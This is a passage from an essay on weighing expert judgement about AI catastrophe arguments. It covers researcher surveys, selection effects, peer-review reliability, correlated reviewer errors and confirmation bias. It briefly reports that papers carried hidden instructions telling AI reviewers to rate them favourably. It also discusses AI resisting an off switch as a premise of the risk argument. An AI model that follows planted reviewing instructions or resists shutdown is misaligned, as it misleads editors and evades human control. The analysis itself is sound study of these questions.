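Machine-learning researchers find out within hours or days whether a training method works, so their intuitions about training deserve some trust. They have had no comparable practice at forecasting their field over decades. According to Portfolio, the median respondent to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so a large change may have been reasonable, but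 the size of the change also suggests that the earlier date was poorly supported.

Philosophers are good at spotting invalid inferences and words that change meaning during an argument. They get feedback mostly from other philosophers, and their training doesn't seem to make their intuitions much steadier. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. Thorstad's written objections to instrumental convergence are therefore better evidence than his probability estimate of 0.00002%.

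Superforecasters come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but only for questions that resolve within a few years. AI safety specialists know the arguments best, and their experiments give them feedback about how current systems behave, but nobody gets feedback about AI takeover. Goldman's test of interests also counts against the specialists, whose careers depend on the danger being real, and against the machine-learning researchers, whose careers would suffer if governments restricted their work.

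No group is expert on the whole argument, as Karnofsky concluded in 2016, but different groups can judge different premises. Machine-learning researchers are best placed to judge how hard alignment is, and philosophers to judge whether power-seeking follows from bad goals. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that people would fail to contain the damage, is largely about how governments and companies handle disasters. None of the twelve reviewers came to the report as a specialist in that, and this premise is among those they disagreed about most.

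### Who becomes a specialist

People who find an argument weak rarely spend years studying it. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear the case for AI catastrophe and 200 find it convincing. A quarter of those 200 go on to specialise in AI safety, but only 1% of the other 800 do. The field then consists of 50 believers and 8 sceptics, so 86% of specialists accept the argument. If the researchers' first impressions had nothing to do with whether the argument was sound, a bad argument would have produced the same majority, so the majority is not evidence that the argument is sound (its likelihood ratio is 1).

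In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 15% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The percentages alone don't show why. The specialists may know something their colleagues don't, but it is at least as likely that religious people are more inclined to choose the subject.

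The same process removes believers from the group of outsiders, but its effect there is much smaller. In the example, 150 of the 942 people who remain outside the field (16%) find the argument convincing, compared with 20% at the start. Other filters may matter more for outsiders. People who expect AI to end in disaster have a reason not to spend a career building it, and surveys about the question may miss those who think it is silly and don't bother to respond.

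Changes of mind after long study would be better evidence about an argument than the size of the majority that accepts it. Suppose a field has fifty believers and eight sceptics. If five of the sceptics came to accept the argument after studying it and only two of the believers abandoned it, first impressions couldn't explain these changes, although social pressure within the field might. Reviewers who study the argument because somebody asked them to, as Carlsmith's did, also reduce the bias that arises when people choose to study arguments they already find convincing. But whoever asks them still chooses them and often pays them.

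The definition of an expert can filter AI risk sceptics out of a panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its organisers looked for people with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions related to harms from AI. Few people build such a career if they think the harms are trivial. The organisers invited 826 people from a database and from participants' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 of the study's 272 experts presumably came through a public self-nomination form and the team's professional networks.

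Matching judges very strictly to questions causes a different problem, because it can leave few people to judge each question. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. The top-rated area, how new abilities emerge as AI systems grow, received a perfect score for importance from just three people. The invitation list consisted mainly of researchers who had written key publications in each area, so some respondents were probably rating the importance of their own work.

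### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can reach who has recently published at any of six leading venues, so it doesn't have to decide who is an expert. For the edition it published in September 2026, it removed replies from people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580, according to Portfolio. About 10% of those invited replied, compared with 15% for the previous edition.

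The median answer of 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power is a poor summary of the respondents' views. Across three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and concludes that non-experts have no consensus to defer to. Goldman's second test, counting the experts on each side, is therefore of little help here.

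A low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't prove it. If about half of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, and we assume nothing about the 90% who didn't reply, the share of all invited researchers who would say the same could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 edition, suspected that many researchers who weren't worried about AI never opened the survey.

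AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to doubt that this had a large effect. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as respondents overall. The 5% therefore wasn't produced by enthusiasts for the subject, although this doesn't show how people who ignored the email would have answered. AI Impacts did find one bias that would have lowered the survey's risk estimates. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average, and those who did reply gave higher risks.

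The wording of the questions about dates mattered much more. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date when machines can automate every occupation can't logically be later than the date when they can do every task. But Grace and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts had randomly assigned the questions to different respondents, so few can have noticed the conflict. In the latest edition the gap was still 56 years.

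People with skilled intuition about a date should give roughly the same answer however the question is worded. If their answers change with the wording, that is good evidence that Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition don't hold. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a median year, and suggests the summary that experts see a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

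Answers about extinction varied less. All the 2023 versions had medians of 5% or 10%, though the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%. A different kind of question can still give a very different impression. Portfolio mentions another survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Campaigners on either side can quote the finding they prefer, but the two are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about disinformation.

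Most questions in these surveys are about what will happen, and respondents can answer them without having considered any argument. A few are about the arguments themselves. In the 2016 edition, the organisers showed respondents part of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about highly advanced AI. They also asked how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents thought this likely or quite likely and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent in the same survey gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Many researchers evidently took the danger seriously but rejected one of the best-known arguments for it.

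### "They have not engaged with the argument"

People who worry about AI often say that sceptical experts don't know the arguments. Field (2025) tested how far this is true in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which overstates their ignorance. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem.

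An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gave a different impression because it used a broader term. It described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and the researchers surveyed reported moderate familiarity with it on average. A researcher can know about AI safety in that sense without having met the argument for catastrophe.

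Field's respondents were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated if they knew about instrumental convergence. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The sample included very few safety researchers, probably seven, since all nine of their average scores are exact multiples of one-seventh. They came mainly from the fellowship that funded the study.

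The study also included a small experiment that avoids this selection problem. Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings by Russell, Aschenbrenner and the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The warnings had no clear effect on opinion. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument to be persuaded, but the reading took less than five minutes, and a text that short can't present the argument as fully as a detailed report.

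Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding the idea. Most respondents didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The specialists also knew somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine-learning concepts.

The reply is strongest when a critic's objection has a well-known answer that the critic doesn't address. Among Field's respondents, 15% of those who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. A critic who relies on the off switch without considering that a system might have reason to prevent people from using it has missed a step of the argument. But the objection that current training methods don't produce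 stable goals can be a good one even if the critic has never heard of instrumental convergence.

In 2008 and 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence considered long-term risks, and its report described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky was unmoved, telling the economist Robin Hanson in an online exchange that he had no particular evidence that the panel had broken the problem into parts, and that he expected such people to make snap judgements. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had not put his main arguments into a compact paper in a standard journal, and had not asked the panel's members for their reasons. If Yudkowsky made it hard for experts to engage and then ignored them for not engaging, no expert's disagreement could change his mind.

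Yudkowsky said he would take notice if someone described a different feedback process from the one he expected to drive an intelligence explosion and showed that it fitted the historical evidence equally well, whether or not they had read his work. That is a fair standard, because a critic can meet it and still disagree. But when someone asked how much of his writing a world-class AI expert would have to read before he felt a need to explain their disagreement, he gave no amount. Without a limit, he could always say that a critic had not read enough.

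A programme that treats disagreement as proof that the critic has not understood disqualifies every critic. It can avoid this by saying in advance what engagement requires, and choosing a requirement that an opponent could meet. The economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test" is a suitable one. A critic passes by stating the other side's view so well that its supporters can't tell the critic from one of themselves.

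The programme must also apply the standard to its supporters. Field reports that 77% of his respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and he treats this as support for taking the risks seriously. He explains scepticism by unfamiliarity with certain concepts, but most of the 77% knew little about those concepts either. Since 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% must have held both views. Similarly, anyone who cites AI Impacts' median as an expert endorsement can't dismiss sceptics in the same survey because they had not studied the question.

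Even when a reader holds praise and criticism to the same standard, they can deserve different weights if reviewers' snap judgements tend in one direction. Suppose 60% of a panel reject an argument without thinking about it. The other 40% examine it, and they reject it 20% of the time if it is sound and 90% of the time if it is not. A random member then has a 68% chance of rejecting a sound argument and a 96% chance of rejecting an unsound one, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.71. An acceptance has a ratio of 8, because only members who examined the argument ever accept it. A reader who initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to 41% after a rejection or raise it to 89% after an acceptance. On these figures, rejection is weak evidence, but the reader can't ignore it. If the snap judgements came instead from admirers who approved of everything Yudkowsky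 wrote, the panel's praise would be the weaker evidence.

### How often reviewers agree

Even qualified reviewers who have read the work carefully often disagree about its quality. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who were running NeurIPS, sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees without telling the reviewers which papers these were. The committees reached different decisions on 43 (26%). More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Cortes and Lawrence later found no relation between the reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often other researchers had cited those papers.

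Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so committees that decided at random would have disagreed on about 35%. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had rerun the process.

If two committees each accept 23% of papers and disagree on 23%, the first accepts 50% of the papers that the second accepts and 15% of those that the second rejects. Acceptance by one committee is therefore evidence that the other would accept the paper, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. It could be weaker evidence that the paper is right, because both committees might like the same fashionable mistake.

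Journal reviewers often disagree about the same manuscript. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (2010), Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. They found an average kappa of 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In studies that used correlations, the average was 0.34. AI risk arguments are probably harder to review consistently than ordinary papers, because their reviewers come from different fields and share no standard for good work.

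Adding reviewers reduces this noise. If the correlation between individual reviewers is 0.34, the average scores of two panels of eight would have a correlation of about 0.8. But this measures only how closely the panels would agree, and they could agree because of shared knowledge or a shared mistake.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

To see how much a shared mistake matters, suppose each reviewer's estimate is the truth plus an error. All the errors have the same variance σ², the usual measure of their spread, and the correlation between any two is ρ. The average of n estimates then has variance

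σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ² ÷ m. The two are equal when

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so m is the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth. Eight reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8. More reviewers hardly help, because m can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

| Reviewers | Worth if ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
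|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The last row uses the sample size of AI Impacts' latest survey. A sample that size can measure what researchers think quite precisely, but if the researchers share even a modest error, the sample is no better a guide to what will happen than ten independent opinions.

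A unanimous panel is also weaker evidence when its members' errors are positively correlated. Suppose each favourable verdict alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. Eight independent verdicts would have a combined ratio of 256 and would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 99.6%. If the errors follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, the combined ratio is about 3.4, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 77%. Goldman describes the extreme case, a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, his followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many followers he has.

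Nobody has measured ρ for reviewers of AI risk arguments, and measuring it directly would require knowing the right answers. But some causes of correlation are easy to see. Reviewers read the same few books and often know one another, and some see earlier estimates before giving their own, as Aschenbrenner saw Carlsmith's. Wide disagreement doesn't prove that reviewers are independent. If the six-premise format made all of Carlsmith's reviewers' estimates three times too low, those estimates would still differ by a factor of nearly four million.

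### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers who use the same AI model to write their reviews introduce a new source of shared error. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined 75,800 reviews for ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, and classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Its software can make mistakes, and the company benefits from the publicity, but other evidence shows that the practice is common. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a third such conference, hid instructions in submitted papers that would leave traces in a review if the reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot. They rejected nearly 500 papers because reviewers connected with those papers had broken a promise not to use AI.

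The ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If AI-written reviews were spread among them at random, about one paper in five would have received at least two. Two such reviews might provide little more evidence than one, even if they came from different companies' models. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes.

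Authors can manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 papers containing hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. A human reviewer would be unlikely to notice such instructions, but they could influence every AI-written review of the paper.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question about extinction, averaging five answers from each model. The 10% figure matches the median answer of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey. The match is weak confirmation, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, including many articles that quote experts' estimates of the risk. The models' answers are therefore probably not independent of the experts' answers, and if the models' errors have a correlation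 of 0.5, all 241 models together are worth about two independent opinions.

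## Confirmation bias in reading the outcome

Even when reviewers are well qualified and judge independently, readers can misjudge the verdict because they already want a particular one. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) defines confirmation bias as a tendency to give weight to whatever supports one's own opinion and to overlook or dismiss whatever contradicts it. People who show this bias are often trying to be fair. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998), a survey of the psychology, distinguishes it from fraud, in which a person knowingly distorts the evidence, and from open advocacy, in which everyone knows that the speaker is arguing for one side.

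Confirmation bias can affect an external review when a programme chooses its reviewers, when people read the reviews, and when they decide whether to ask for more.

Researchers may choose friendly reviewers without meaning to bias the result. People commonly test an idea by looking for cases where it should hold, and MacCoun notes that this is sometimes an efficient way to reach the truth. Someone who wants comments on a paper about power-seeking AI will naturally think of people who find the subject interesting, and most of them will already take it seriously.

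Supporters may also judge hostile reviews more harshly than friendly ones. This is hard to notice, because every fault they find may be real. Suppose a programme receives ten favourable and ten unfavourable reviews, and four in each group contain a serious mistake. A supporter who checks only the unfavourable ones will correctly discard four and count ten favourable reviews against six unfavourable. If she had checked them all, she would have counted six of each.

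Finally, people may stop looking once they get a pleasing answer. MacCoun describes an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which students tested themselves for a fictitious enzyme. Those whose result suggested a danger to their health were more than twice as likely as the others to repeat the test. A programme does the same if it seeks a second opinion only after an objection. If it then publishes only the praise, that praise is weaker evidence than it looks, as in the earlier example of the twenty academics.

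### Identical methods, different results

Mahoney ran one of the earliest experiments on this bias in peer review. Some psychologists had argued that rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, and behaviourists, who used rewards in therapy and teaching, strongly disagreed. Mahoney asked 75 guest reviewers for a behaviourist journal to referee a short paper on the question. The paper described an invented experiment in which children received toy prizes for solving puzzles, and researchers later measured how much the children played with the puzzles without prizes.

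All the referees received the same introduction and methods. In one version, the rewarded children stayed more interested than the others, as behaviourists would hope. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two of the curves, so that the rewarded children were the least interested. A third version contained no results, and two more contained ambiguous results with opposite interpretations. He received 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6.

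| | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed an accidental error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

Referees who saw no results were about as willing to publish the paper as those who saw welcome ones. The bias in recommendations therefore seems to have come from marking down unwelcome results rather than marking up welcome ones.

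The last row of the table reports a comparison that Mahoney hadn't planned. Because of a typing error, the paper said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who saw welcome results caught the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome ones. These groups are small, but the error was real, which is a good reason to ask hostile reviewers for their opinion. If these detection rates applied to an AI risk report, and reviewers never reported errors that weren't there, a clean verdict from a friendly reviewer would have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.3, for the claim that the report is free of such an error. A clean verdict from a hostile reviewer would have a ratio of 3.5. The first would raise a reader's belief in that claim from 50% to 57%, and the second would raise it from 50% to 78%.

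A larger medical trial found a similar pattern. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, scored its methods higher and found fewer errors in it. A later preregistered experiment also found a preference for statistically significant results, but according to Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* the preference was not huge, and earlier studies had generally found larger effects. Neither experiment repeats Mahoney's exactly, because a reviewer can prefer positive findings without having a stake in the theory.

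### Biased assimilation and polarisation

Readers of research show the same bias as referees. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with strong views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates in neighbouring states, and the other compared rates before and after states adopted the penalty. Lord and his colleagues varied which method went with which finding, so the quality of the methods could not explain a preference for one conclusion.

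*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) uses the term biased assimilation for the habit of accepting welcome evidence at face value and examining unwelcome evidence critically. In the paper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated how well two studies had been conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study favouring the death penalty an average of 1.5 and the opposing study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. One supporter praised the careful selection of states when the comparison showed deterrence, while another saw "too many flaws in the picking of the states" when it didn't.

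Scientists show confirmation bias too. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, reports two studies. In the first, he gave advanced science students weak or strong beliefs about fictitious issues, and they judged research to be better when it agreed with those beliefs, especially strong ones. In the second, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, and 131 sceptics, asking them to judge a hypothetical telepathy experiment. Versions of the experiment differed in the quality of their methods and in whether the results were positive. According to the summary in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, and both groups preferred experiments that supported their own side. The bias was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference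 was only marginally significant and the sample included only about 40 sceptics, so this is weak evidence that sceptics are generally more biased. The study does suggest that a reputation for rigour doesn't protect people from the bias.

Biased assimilation has replicated well, at least among people with strong views. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a substantial effect in four studies, though MacCoun notes in his survey that researchers have had trouble reproducing it among moderates.

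Lord and colleagues also claimed that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart, but this claim has held up less well. They asked students how their own opinions had changed. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points towards it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points away. But when Miller and colleagues had neutral raters read participants' essays, the raters saw no significant polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent.

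The best test is in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018). Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people (the number given in a later list of *Errata*) to read two studies that favoured the death penalty, two that opposed it, or some other combination, including inconclusive ones. On a seven-point scale, belief that the death penalty reduces crime was about one point higher after reading two favourable studies than after reading two unfavourable ones, among supporters and opponents alike. Attitudes towards the penalty itself moved less. In an appendix to the published version, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the original 1979 procedure with 118 people and obtained almost the same results, including the self-reported polarisation. The original experiment had no comparison group, so its results appeared to show that people resist evidence.

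A supporter of AI risk research may rate a hostile review as poor and still become less confident after reading it. Biased readers still learn something from reviews, though probably less than they should.

### How both sides can claim any outcome

The psychologist Scott Plous studied how people reacted to reports of a nuclear breakdown that did not end in catastrophe. According to MacCoun, supporters of the technology felt safer afterwards because disaster had been avoided, and opponents felt less safe because it had nearly happened. Supporters and sceptics of an AI risk programme can likewise read each possible outcome of a review as support for their own view. In the table, "refusal" means that someone declined an invitation to review the work, and "silence" means that nobody has published a good counterargument.

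| Outcome | Supporter's reading | Sceptic's reading | What a consistent reader must conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Experts endorse the work | The programme chose its friends, or they only liked the writing | Become more confident if this reviewer praises sound work more often than unsound work, and be prepared to become less confident if the same reviewer withholds praise |
| Serious objection | Only important work attracts serious critics, and the argument can be repaired | An expert has refuted the programme | Check the objection as strictly as you would check praise. If it survives, become less confident in the claim it addresses, and in the conclusion as far as that depends on the claim |
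| Confused objection | The critics have nothing better | The case is so unclear that even experts can't follow it | Hardly change your mind, since the critic has not tested the argument. If many careful readers make the same mistake, blame the writing |
| Refusal | The critics have no answer | Serious people don't waste time on this | Hardly change your mind, unless the person gives a reason or normally accepts such invitations |
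| Silence | Nobody can refute it | Nobody thinks it is worth refuting | Become more confident only as far as somebody would probably have found and published a flaw |

Any one of these readings may be right. The mistake is to hold all the readings in one column. To check for it, a reader can divide 100% among the five outcomes twice, once assuming that the programme's argument is sound and once assuming that it isn't. Here is one set of invented figures, with the belief of a reader who starts at 50%:

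| Outcome | If sound | If unsound | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 15% | 5% | 3 | 75% |
| Serious objection | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Confused objection | 20% | 20% | 1 | 50% |
| Refusal | 25% | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| Silence | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 55% |

A supporter who thinks all five outcomes favour the programme would need a larger number in the "if sound" column on every row. That column would then have a larger total than the other, but both must total 100%. The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who thinks every outcome counts against the programme.

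### Does the lack of a good counterargument support the argument?

Stuart Armstrong, whose failed design for an off switch Yudkowsky counted as progress, argued in 2013 that an argument is probably sound if knowledgeable opponents have repeatedly tried and failed to refute it. His post *The failure of counter-arguments argument* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Armstrong acknowledged that a person who can't find a flaw in an argument may simply have missed it. But he thought critics of the AI risk argument had constantly failed, and gave Karnofsky's 2012 critique as an example because the replies to it mostly rehashed earlier ones. He estimated that the AI risk argument got 30% of its strength from its content and 70% from the failure of counterarguments.

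The principle is correct, but its force depends on how likely a flaw was to come to light. For a reader to learn of a flaw, a competent person must examine the argument, find the flaw and publish it, and the reader must recognise the objection as a good one. Multiplying the chances of these four steps gives the chance that a flawed argument would have been exposed. The figures below are invented, and they assume that a sound argument never meets an objection that the reader finds convincing. If sound arguments sometimes do, the absence of a convincing objection is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

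| | Someone examines it | Finds the flaw | Publishes it | Reader recognises it | Chance of exposure | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known argument | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 8% | 1.09 | 52% |
| Well-studied argument | 95% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 62% | 2.6 | 72% |
| Well-studied argument, biased reader | 95% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 14% | 1.2 | 54% |

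Armstrong's 70% is justified only if a flawed argument would probably have been exposed. Suppose all the evidence together has a likelihood ratio of 10, enough to raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 91%. Likelihood ratios multiply, so the natural way to give the counterarguments 70% of the credit is to raise 10 to the power 0.7, which gives about 5. Silence has a ratio of 5 only if a flawed argument had an 80% chance of being exposed. Yet Armstrong admitted that the most prominent AI researchers had not yet taken "a really good swing at it", and Karnofsky later had the impression that most people working on AI were not interested. In 2013 the AI risk argument was closer to the first row of the table than to the second.

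Several commenters found weaknesses in particular steps. One noted that many of the arguments had been available only in inconvenient forms, and that understanding some of them meant reading half of a long series of Yudkowsky's essays, which would have reduced the number of competent critics. Another pointed out that anyone who controlled a debate could let only bad criticisms through. A third thought that if a hundred experts made the same flawed objection, the later ones would add little. Someone answered that this would strengthen the argument, because it would show that the experts couldn't find a better objection. But the experts may all have stopped at the same obvious reply, in which case a hundred of them examined the argument little more thoroughly than one would have.

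The most damaging criticism was about the last step, the reader's ability to recognise a good objection. Committed creationists also find every counterargument to creationism unconvincing. Armstrong conceded that whether the critics had failed was a "judgement call on my part". As the third row of the table shows, a reader who would recognise only one good objection in five learns almost nothing from finding none. One suggestion in the comments was to show the argument, the rebuttal and the reply to somebody with no prior commitment and ask whether the rebuttal worked, which is better than relying on a supporter's judgement.

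Some commenters went further and cited the "backfire effect", the idea that a strong counterargument makes believers more certain. Another commenter doubted that it would replicate, and he was largely right. Guess and Coppock mention a later project that ran 36 versions of the original experiment on various issues and found the effect in only one.

Another commenter argued that if experts' failure to refute a claim is evidence for it, then its failure to convince them must be evidence against it. He called this the "failure to convince" argument. Someone replied that this was true but only a small worry, because they could think of only one person, Robin Hanson, who had really grappled with the arguments and still rejected them. The two failures have to be weighed together. Suppose an expert who studies a sound argument has a 50% chance of accepting it, a 5% chance of producing an objection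 that seems to refute it, and a 45% chance of doing neither. For an unsound argument, the chances are 10%, 40% and 50%. If the expert does neither, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, which is slight evidence against the argument. A supporter who mentions only the missing refutation would count the same outcome as evidence for it.

Carlsmith's reviewers raised specific objections to instrumental convergence and to the claim that a loss of control would be permanent. Anyone who says today that no good counterargument exists is claiming that these objections fail, and has to show why. If there were still no objections, that would be stronger evidence for the argument than it was in 2013, because far more people have now examined it.

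### When harsher scrutiny is reasonable

Treating surprising evidence with more suspicion is not always a bias. In the earlier example, a reader who was 90% sure that a programme was sound should have become only 72% sure when reviewers looking for a fatal flaw reported one. The objection is still more likely to be mistaken than correct, so she has good reason to check it carefully. Econlib's *I Would Argue* (2013) gives an extreme case. If a premise is 80% likely to be true but leads to a conclusion with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, it makes more sense to reject the premise than to accept the conclusion. A sceptic may therefore reasonably doubt one of Carlsmith's premises without identifying what is wrong with it, if she has independent grounds for thinking catastrophe so improbable.

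The philosopher Thomas Kelly has defended people who examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Any real faults they find are part of their evidence, and it is reasonable to respond to them. But a person who knows she has searched only one side should allow for what she would have found on the other. A supporter of the programme who found serious mistakes in four of ten unfavourable reviews should expect a similar number in the ten favourable ones she hasn't checked.

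Two people who reason correctly can even move further apart after seeing the same evidence, as the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp have shown with models of how people's beliefs fit together. Suppose a supporter and a sceptic of an argument agree that there are two kinds of reviewer. A fair reviewer objects to 20% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones. A rival attacks work that threatens his own, and so objects to 70% of sound arguments but only 40% of unsound ones. The supporter is 90% sure that a certain reviewer is a rival, and the sceptic is 90% sure that he is fair. If the reviewer objects, the likelihood ratio for the supporter is 0.65 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.5, and her belief that the argument is sound rises from 80% to 86%. For the sceptic, the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.33, and his belief falls from 20% to 8%.

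This excuses the supporter only if praise would have disappointed her. By her own figures, praise from this reviewer has a likelihood ratio of 0.35 ÷ 0.56, or 0.63, which should lower her belief from 80% to 71%. If she would have quoted his praise on the programme's website, she did not really believe he was a rival. She also needs to have formed her opinion of him before she knew his verdict.

People can also agree about the evidence and still reach different decisions, because they fear different mistakes. MacCoun gives the probability at which someone should accept a claim as

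threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed truth).

Someone who thinks ignoring a real AI catastrophe would be nine times as bad as preparing for one that never comes should act once the probability reaches 10%, while someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait for 50%. Both thresholds can be reasonable. *Entertaining Without Endorsing* (Schooler, Baumgart and Franklin, 2018) makes a similar distinction between the evidence needed to take an improbable claim seriously and the evidence needed to accept it. But how bad each mistake would be doesn't affect how strongly a review supports the claim, so a review isn't worthless just because accepting its verdict would have bad consequences.

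The experiments suggest that people often go further than these defences justify. Retesting after a surprising medical result is sensible, but the students in Ditto and Lopez's experiment who tested positive also judged the disease to be less serious than other students did, which a surprising result does not justify. Mahoney's behaviourists could reasonably have suspected a hidden mistake in the unwelcome study, but that would hardly justify giving the same written methods a much lower mark. Lord and colleagues objected most strongly to students using their beliefs to discount the unwelcome study and then treating the remaining evidence as new support for those beliefs. The reader who started at 90% makes this mistake if she dismisses the fatal objection because she is already 90% sure, and then cites the programme's survival of the review as further support. Her initial confidence is already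 fully counted in the 72% she is left with after the objection, compared with 22% for a reader who started at 50%.

### What a reader can do alone

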